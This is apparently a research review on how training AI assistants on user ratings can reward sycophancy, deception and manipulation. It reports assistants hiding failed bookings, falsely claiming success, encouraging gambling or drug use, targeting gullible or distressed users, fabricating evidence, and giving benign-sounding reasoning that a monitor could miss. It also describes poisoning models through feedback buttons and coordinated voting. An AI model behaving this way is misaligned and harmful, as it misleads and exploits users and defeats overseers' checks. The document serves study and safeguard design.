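Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, so they are the closest of the three to thumbs ratings. In these results, the gap was widest for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, among the kinds of claim in the paper's main comparison. Such claims come up when people ask for advice about a quarrel, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

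An automated judge can also reward agreement without any user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They trained a small Llama model with each rubric. On average, the trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 37.9 percent after training with a neutral judge and 36.9 percent with rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. These effects are small, even though the values were picked to produce them. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

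People want some warmth from an assistant. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be supportive, but noted that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. The complaints about GPT‑5's coldness show that a correction can go too far. Meta's heart reward shows the opposite risk, since its warmer tone came with lower helpfulness scores.

### Results for 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time in one check and 93 percent in another. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent for the best model to 47.88 percent for the worst, with some Claude models close to zero. This range suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy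 on this kind of test.

But the test doesn't penalise a model for disagreeing too much. Every message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and only agreement could count as a failure, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence that a model resists false claims, but not that it agrees when it should.

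Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 6.97 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the cause wasn't just the extra text. These results make it more plausible that memory contributed to ChatGPT's behaviour in April 2025. However, the users were invented and their profiles were short and tidy, while real memory may contain less useful or more scattered information.

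The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2 percent for messages that showed little openness to another view and 14.0 percent for messages that showed a lot.

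## Misleading users and singling out the susceptible

Users can see flattery in the reply itself, but a system rewarded for approval can also gain by controlling what they know. Suppose the support assistant can run a line test, but 30 percent of the tests crash. Customers rate the chat 5 if the assistant reports a completed test and 2 if it admits a crash, so an honest assistant averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. If engineers cut the crash rate to 20 percent, its average rises to 4.4. If the assistant instead reports every test as completed, its average rises to 5, because customers can't see whether a test crashed.

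*Feedback gaming* means getting positive feedback by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it. If an assistant occasionally reports a false success, training will make such reports more common because they earn high ratings, even if the assistant has no plan to deceive.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. The study used two tasks with known answers. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.

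The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. They also hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

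Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares wrong outputs on the same questions. Carelessness doesn't explain the change either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

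Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the program written before RLHF.

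When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Missing text in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported a serious flaw in how those rewards operated, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. In the re-runs, the trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

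Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

They next reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model and prompting. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had gone. The other changes were therefore enough to stop the fall, which partly conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. The reward still didn't measure correctness, since it rose while accuracy stayed near chance.

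The critique by Chandna and colleagues is limited because they didn't repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other reading experiment, which had the same faults. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

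Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that smaller companies often have to shorten texts during training. But the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention either limit.

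The reading results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed annotators, but better evidence about what happens when the model lacks the facts and the scorer can't check them. Users often can't check them either, as when a customer asks about a fault in a cable under the street.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were paid to find mistakes, and the model had no information about them. Users often want a particular answer, and they reveal a lot about themselves. Williams and colleagues studied this situation with simulated users. The assistant was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Another copy of the model played the user in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o mini did so in the fourth. Each round had four steps:

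1. The assistant talks to simulated users, each starting from a new situation.
2. The user model rates the assistant's messages from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the assistant on those examples, and the next round begins with the updated assistant.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. These were the four settings:

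| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Apparent progress, although the booking tool always failed | Hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | An undecided user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the harms |
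| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original assistant behaved well in almost all these conversations, except sometimes when giving advice on risky actions. Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted approval for taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called this a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive.

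The booking assistant had the same incentive as in the line-test example. A user might ask for theatre tickets, and the booking tool would return a database error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it ignored the error and asked for more details, or questioned whether the user should go at all, for example because of the weather in New York.

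Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased substantially.

### Aiming at 2 percent of users

So far, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the failed booking, since no user could see the error, but many people in therapy would dislike being encouraged to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. The assistant saw notes on each user's history and character, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

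Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with almost everyone else. The researchers saw little sign that the effect faded as that share fell.

A calculation with invented ratings shows why this pays. Suppose the 2 percent rate harmful encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. The average ratings are:

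Honest advice for everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

Encouragement for the 2 percent only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.1 points. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement and no sign of which users were harmed. On a service with ten million users, the 2 percent would be 200,000 people.

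In practice, the assistant has to infer who is gameable. If a user has probability p of being gameable, encouragement gets a higher expected rating when 9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p), that is, when p is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. Suppose 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of other users mention that they rely on the assistant for every decision. For a user who mentions this, p rises from 2 percent to about 65 percent, so encouragement gets the higher expected rating. But about 35 percent of the users who mention it aren't gameable, and they would get the harmful advice too.

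Williams and colleagues also tested whether the assistant needed to be told that users were gullible. They made half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in colour, linking gameable users to red objects and the others to blue ones. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the assistant more cautious at first, slowing its discovery of harmful replies that earned high ratings.

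In another version, both groups began with identical information, so the assistant could tell them apart only by what they wrote during the conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. With equal numbers in each group, about one in five harmful conversations was with someone who wouldn't have rewarded the harmful behavior.

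Removing obvious labels such as "vulnerable" from a user's profile may therefore not prevent targeting, because any detail that correlates with unusual ratings could serve the same purpose. But the tests with colours and identical openings used an even split of gameable and non-gameable users, so they don't show how well such weak clues would work if only 2 percent were gameable.

### Safety data and filtering

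Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. This may be because the safety examples rarely conflicted with what the assistant learned from user feedback, so it could learn to refuse the kinds of harmful request found in the safety data and still encourage a gambler who seemed likely to reward it.

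The second remedy used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, including ones the user had liked. The researchers tried a simple instruction to identify harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried treating the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of different versions didn't reliably help.

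In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this steering, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Asking about the weather can be sensible advice, so the filter had to detect that the assistant's question served to avoid admitting a failure. The steering may be worse for users than the false claims, because a traveller with a false confirmation will probably find out, while one who has been talked out of the trip may never learn that the tool failed.

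Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political settings, where GPT-4o mini detected most of the harmful replies and removed them from the training data. The assistant still learned to produce such replies from borderline conversations that passed the filter. If mildly encouraging replies consistently get better ratings than cautious ones, training can push the assistant further in that direction than any example in its training data. A filter may therefore need to check for harmful trends in the ratings as well as individual harmful replies.

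### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether a model's feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test gives a model unfinished sentences and measures how offensive its completions are.

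Training on user ratings often had no effect on test scores. When 2 percent of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety data to the training made some harmful models score better, even though they still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations.

The tests didn't include the situations in which the harm occurred. Quiz questions don't involve a failed booking that the model could conceal or a lonely user asking for permission to relapse. The harmful therapy replies were also warm and supportive, so a search for offensive language could easily miss them.

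Testing with typical users wouldn't necessarily solve this. If 2 percent of users are gameable and an assistant harms all of them but nobody else, a small random sample could easily miss the harm. A developer needs to test conversations from the groups that rate the assistant unusually, and report the results for each group separately.

However, the behaviour sometimes extended beyond one setting. An assistant trained to give advice on risky actions also consistently lied about bookings, although it had never been trained on them. A test that included a failed booking would have revealed this lying.

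Reading a model's reasoning wasn't a simple solution either. Williams and colleagues asked the therapy assistant to write out its reasons before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as in the user's interest, and only rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. These explanations may not reflect how the model produced its replies, so they don't establish that it intended to manipulate anyone. But a monitor looking only for stated bad intentions would miss many cases.

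### Whether simulated users are a fair test

The main objection is that the researchers designed conditions that favoured manipulation. They created users who rewarded harmful advice, and the user model applied those preferences consistently. They also made every booking fail. In the advice setting, a user who tried something harmful had a good experience, which improved the later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this is unrealistic, but they set out to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

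They reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough. Some people prefer validation to correction, and many rate a conversation before its consequences appear. Users also can't see everything an assistant does, and a few may deliberately reward harmful replies. The experiment in which 2 percent of users were exploitable supports this argument, because the majority's sensible ratings didn't protect the minority.

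The reply is less convincing about how easily the assistant could learn from real ratings. Most people never rate a response, and those who do may rate inconsistently. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta also combine user reactions with other rewards, which could outweigh the small gain from targeting a minority. But a large service collects far more feedback than this experiment did, so its assistant could learn a weaker pattern.

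Williams and colleagues didn't test this on real users because repeatedly deploying these assistants would have been expensive and could have raised ethical problems. They relied partly on Wen and colleagues' study for evidence that real people can be misled, and that support is now weaker. Carroll co-wrote both the critique and the study by Williams and colleagues, so he was questioning evidence that his earlier paper had used. He and his co-authors on the critique still consider the incentive real, but they distinguish feedback from users, who may reward what they want to hear, from the judgments of paid annotators.

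### Newer models and cases outside the laboratory

Two studies from 2026 test parts of this argument with newer models, though neither repeats the training on user ratings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for changing a listener's beliefs. Small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger Qwen model as the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue from a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

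For a juror whose belief started at 10 percent, training the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also linked to larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Wei and colleagues found that later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same invented claims as false, so some of the fabrication may have come from a failure to check the evidence rather than from deliberate deception.

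The model got more reward by changing what the juror believed, whether or not the evidence supported it, so the study shows the incentive very directly. But it doesn't measure what happens when an assistant is trained to please its users, because the juror was a language model and a prosecutor's job is to persuade.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied targeting without training models on feedback. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and added a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model wouldn't normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

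Fourteen of the models followed such instructions. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or financial difficulty to support the sale. To isolate targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who disclosed a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who stated the opposite, and subtracted any difference found without the instruction. Across nine open models, the instruction increased the models' use of customers' circumstances to pressure them by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For money troubles, the difference was 10.4 points.

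The models exploited only some weaknesses. They put less pressure on customers who said they knew little about the subject than on knowledgeable ones, and whether a customer had anyone to ask made no difference to the pressure. Still, the results show that many recent models can already tailor a sales argument to a person's troubles. A reward for sales or approval could reinforce that ability, but the study doesn't test this.

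Evidence from real products is suggestive but much less controlled. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot from Chai, the company whose engagement training Irvine and colleagues described. Williams and colleagues find that the published screenshots resemble their own models' behaviour and suggest that engagement training could have contributed. But these platforms may also attract more vulnerable users, and a chatbot can give dangerous replies without such training. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same chatbot on the kinds of conversation in which people came to harm, both before and after engagement training.

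## How the metric drifts and how outsiders can distort it

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, every round of training drew on the same kinds of user. Real users leave, arrive and change their minds, so a score can move even if the assistant's replies stay the same. *Drift* is a change over time in what a metric measures, or whom it measures, while the metric keeps its name. It has four sources, and each needs a different check:

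| Source of drift | What changes | How a developer could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave or arrive | Who gives the ratings | Follow everyone who started in the same month, including those who leave |
| Users change their standards | How the same people rate the same reply | Ask them to rate old replies again |
| The system changes users' preferences | What people want after using it | Randomly give users different versions and compare them |
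| The reward model gets out of date | The outputs it has to score | Collect new ratings and compare them with its predictions |

### Users who leave

Suppose the internet provider's support assistant flatters everyone. Of 1,000 customers, 600 like flattery and approve of the replies, and 400 dislike it and don't approve. In each round, 20 percent of the remaining dissatisfied customers stop using the assistant:

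| Round | Customers who like flattery | Customers who dislike it | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 1 | 600 | 320 | 65% |
| 2 | 600 | 256 | 70% |
| 3 | 600 | 205 | 75% |
| 4 | 600 | 164 | 79% |
| 5 | 600 | 131 | 82% |

Approval has risen by 22 points, though neither the replies nor anyone's opinion has changed. The assistant still satisfies 600 people, 60 percent of those who started.

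The damage gets worse if the provider retrains its reward model on the remaining customers' choices between a flattering reply and a plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering reply's lead in reward is the logarithm of the ratio of customers who prefer it to customers who prefer the plain reply. As the second group shrinks from 400 to 131, that lead nearly quadruples, from ln(600/400), or 0.41, to ln(600/131), or 1.52.

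New customers don't necessarily correct this. Suppose 60 people who like flattery and 40 who dislike it join each round, while 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second leave. The groups settle at 60/0.05 = 1,200 and 40/0.20 = 200. Approval then stays at 86 percent, although only 60 percent of newcomers like flattery. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a similar balance of arrivals and departures. Its main measure of success is the number of users who remain. In the first example, that number would have fallen from 1,000 to 731 while approval rose.

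Retraining can also drive people away. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated two groups of 1,000 users who left in proportion to the errors a model made on their data. At first, the model was about equally accurate for both groups. By chance, one group then had slightly more data, and retraining favoured that group. After 500 rounds, the other group had almost vanished from the data.

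A simpler example from the same paper shows why. Half the users want a value of −1, which could stand for a blunt tone, and half want +1, a flattering one. A user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the value they want, and a share e^−loss of users stay each round. With equal groups, the best compromise is 0, and about 37 percent of each group stay. Equal numbers of newcomers then join both groups. If one group gets slightly larger, retraining moves the tone towards what it wants, so more of its members stay and more of the other group leave. Near the balanced point, the imbalance grows by about 10 percent a round (a factor of 3/e). Without retraining, the newcomers would shrink it by 63 percent a round.

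### How much an assistant's users changed

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied whether people used a real smartphone assistant less after it gave an unhelpful reply. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took one request from each of about 14,000 users in August 2021, and human reviewers judged whether the reply had helped. Users were less likely to return after an unhelpful reply. The difference in return rates peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours. The study was observational, so the researchers adjusted for differences in device, type of request and past activity.

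They also give a formula for how such departures distort a survey of active users. In their illustration, 60 percent of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, so measured satisfaction is 68 percent. With the 3.2-point gap they measured, the formula gives just under 61 percent. One bad reply therefore causes little distortion, but it could grow if the same people keep getting bad replies.

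A second study followed 5,000 users for six months. At first, newcomers' requests scored about 30 percent higher than other users' on perplexity, a measure of how unusual the wording is, but the difference gradually disappeared. Requests from people who soon dropped out had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply to a high-perplexity request.

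The assistant's success rate could therefore rise even if the assistant didn't improve. Some people who made difficult requests left, and others apparently learned to make easier ones. The study doesn't show how much each contributed. Its "newcomers" also included some existing users who had been inactive for 60 days. Xiu and colleagues recommend that surveys draw from a full list of users, not only active ones, and that tests deliberately include unusual requests. Their data predate today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may be different now.

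### Users whose standards change

Users who stay can also come to judge the same reply differently. Suppose customers rate the assistant by how far it exceeds their expectations, and each month their expectations move halfway towards its actual performance. If its repair rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, it exceeds expectations by 20 points at first, then by 10, 5 and so on. After six months, ratings are almost back where they started, although the assistant still fixes 80 percent of connections. In the robot trust models described earlier, trust also changes with each success or failure, but the way a person reacts to those outcomes is assumed to stay the same.

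*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's moral preferences over time. For participants with unstable preferences, models trained on their earlier answers became less accurate over time in three of four settings. If these people had just answered inconsistently, the error should have been high from the start but stayed roughly level. The error grew instead, which suggests that at least some preferences had changed. The questions concerned moral choices, though, so we can't use the result to estimate how quickly chatbot users change their ratings.

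An assistant with memory faces a similar problem with each person. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on conversation histories in which life events change a user's preferences. A model fails if it keeps ranking replies by a preference the user no longer has. A customer who once wanted brief instructions might need detailed ones after moving house, but short replies could keep getting a high predicted score.

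Longer use can also make people more trusting, as in the field study of logistics professionals described earlier, but that doesn't necessarily mean their standards have changed.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the result.

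The researchers ask when repeated retraining reaches a stable model, meaning one that best fits the data its own use produces. Under their assumptions, it does so if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. If the data change too much, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

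A stable model can still be a poor guide to what people want. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose average watch time is s + b × prediction, where s, the *stable signal*, is the part that doesn't depend on the platform, and b is the strength of the feedback. If s is 10 minutes and b is 0.5, successive predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at s/(1 − b) = 20. The prediction is then exactly right, but half the watching comes from the platform's promotion.

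If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. A penalty δ on large predictions can prevent this, and the predictions then settle at s/(1 + δ − b). Hardt proves that with a suitable penalty, retraining recovers the relative sizes of the stable signals even if feedback is very strong.

That result is reassuring only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose a second video has a stable signal of 8 and feedback of 0.7. Without a penalty, its prediction settles at 8/0.3, or 26.7, so it outranks the first video. A penalty above 0.5 restores the right order in this case, but makes both predictions too low. The stable signal may also differ from quality. If customers like flattery regardless of what the assistant has done before, retraining recovers that liking as part of the signal.

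Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback from three successive models. In the first example, predictions rise by 5 and then by 2.5, so b is 2.5/5, or 0.5, and the stable signal is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. The calculation fails if the feedback or users' tastes change between rounds for other reasons, as they often would in a real product.

Trust may complicate the feedback further. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes work in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust, which changes how much later predictions affect outcomes. Retraining still converges under a suitable condition.

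### Systems that benefit from changing their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine when a learning system will exploit its influence over the data it receives. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks could earn more reward by getting better at predicting them, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict or making the remaining readers' interests more predictable.

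The researchers tested this with a simple game. An agent gained half a point by defecting but earned one point less in the next round. They trained it to consider only the current round, so they expected it to defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added an outer procedure that trained many agents and periodically replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Agents trained this way often gave up the immediate reward for the later one, although the rewards hadn't changed.

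In a toy news recommender, the same outer procedure improved predictions faster, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded about 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing a topic makes readers more interested in it, so the simulation shows how selection can amplify influence, not how strongly real readers respond. They also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

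Choosing between chatbot versions by A/B test resembles this outer procedure. A company that keeps the version people return to most often could favour one that changes what they want, even if training never rewarded that directly.

### Which preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximise when it can change a person's preferences. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Three in a row score +100 in total, so a system that judges each one by his preferences at the time has an incentive to convert him.

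This seriously harms Bob by his earlier preferences but benefits him by his later ones. Using only the earlier preferences can trap people in views they would have outgrown and make them miserable, even though it looks safer. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now dislikes every moment.

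Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

| Preferences the system uses | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may block a change of mind or cause later misery |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person develop better ones, and may still influence them |
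| Current ones, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Harmful influence can pay off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| All possible ones, with action allowed only if none rates the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

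They liken click-maximising recommenders to the first row. Standard RLHF is closer to the second row, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

A system that plans only a short way ahead won't pursue influence that takes many steps, but it can still produce clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click at once and reduces trust later, so the system needs a longer horizon to detect the loss. Over a long horizon, though, it can increase its reward by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily help, because Bob will now report that he wants conspiracy theories.

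These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the system knows everyone's possible preferences. They show that each answer can fail, but not how often. The dilemma hardly arises for a router repair, since customers want a working connection both before and after the chat. It is much harder to avoid when conversations are about politics, relationships or habits. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the approving AI left people more convinced that they were in the right, so a rating collected after such a chat already reflects the changed opinion.

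### Reward models that fall behind

A reward model can become less accurate even if its users stay the same, because the assistant starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the quality declines in their experiments to this. At Meta, however, the heart classifier's predictions closely matched live results across ten earlier chat models, so accuracy doesn't always decline. A large error doesn't prove that a reward model is out of date, because the error may have been there from the start, as in Wahi's toy calculation.

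The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh ratings, but those ratings also reflect every change in the users. In the flattery example, a reward model trained after the first round reflects the original 60–40 split, while one trained after the fifth reflects an 82–18 split. The new model may be better at scoring recent replies but a worse guide to what the original customers wanted. Scoring the same replies with both models would show the difference, and ratings from a fixed panel could help explain it.

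### Coordinated votes and planted claims

Outsiders can also distort a metric on purpose. Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena turn votes between pairs of answers into model scores. Suppose two models have each won 500 of their 1,000 direct comparisons, and a coordinated group adds 50 votes for one of them. Its win rate rises to 52.4 percent, a lead of about 17 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. This could reorder closely matched models but would hardly affect the order of models with very different scores. The added votes can also affect training, since developers can build reward models from this kind of voting data, as Wen and colleagues did.

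Rare signals are easier to distort. At Meta's rate of about 1,000 hearts per million messages, a hundred false hearts would raise the count by 10 percent, about the same increase as the lower love weight produced in Meta's test.

Limiting each account's influence helps if the false feedback comes from a few accounts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers approve of a reply, and three accounts add 300 approvals. Approval rises from 20 to 38 percent, but if each account counts only once, it stays at about 20 percent. Somebody with hundreds of accounts could get around the limit, so the people running a ranking or product also need to look for accounts that behave alike. Hiding the models' names until people have voted makes it harder to favour one, unless voters can recognise it by its style.

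*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that an attacker could use feedback buttons to plant false claims in what a model later wrote for other people, even though users can only praise or criticise what the model has already written. The attacker needed only prompts and ratings, with no access to the training system. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, which persisted when the training data also included honest feedback. The effects also carried over from contrived conversations to ordinary ones.

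This works because the person who gives the rating also controls the conversation being rated. A developer could ask independent raters to judge the same reply without the surrounding conversation, and could check factual claims before training on ratings that praise them. Testing each new model on a fixed set of factual questions could catch some planted claims, but only on subjects the questions cover.

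Discarding unusual ratings is another option, but it can remove honest ratings from a minority of users. After five rounds in the flattery example, customers who dislike flattery make up only 18 percent of users. A filter that discarded their ratings would remove the main evidence of why others like them had left.

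## Safeguards and how well they have worked

Most safeguards either weaken the optimisation or try to improve how outputs are scored. A few check the result against evidence that the optimiser can't influence. Researchers have tested these methods mainly with reward models, language-model judges and simulated users, and much less with live user feedback.

### Limiting the optimisation

For a fixed scorer, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/c), where c is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Wahi used this formula in place of training.

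The formula can be applied to the earlier best-of-n example, in which 5 percent of the support assistant's drafts are convincing errors that outscore the correct ones:

| Penalty weight | Correct replies | Convincing errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 60% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 63% | 0.89 |

A weight of 0.2 works well, while 0.05 leaves the assistant worse than it was before optimisation. The average score rises with each row of the table, so the provider can't use it to choose the weight, and someone has to check which replies are correct.

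Wahi also gives a general limit on how much worse the scorer's overestimates can get:

Increase in average overestimate ≤ M · √(KL / 2)

Here M is the width of the range in which the scorer's errors fall. If the errors all fall between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows at most 0.1 of extra overestimation, and a divergence of 0.5 allows at most 0.5. A tight limit on divergence therefore keeps the extra overestimation small, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

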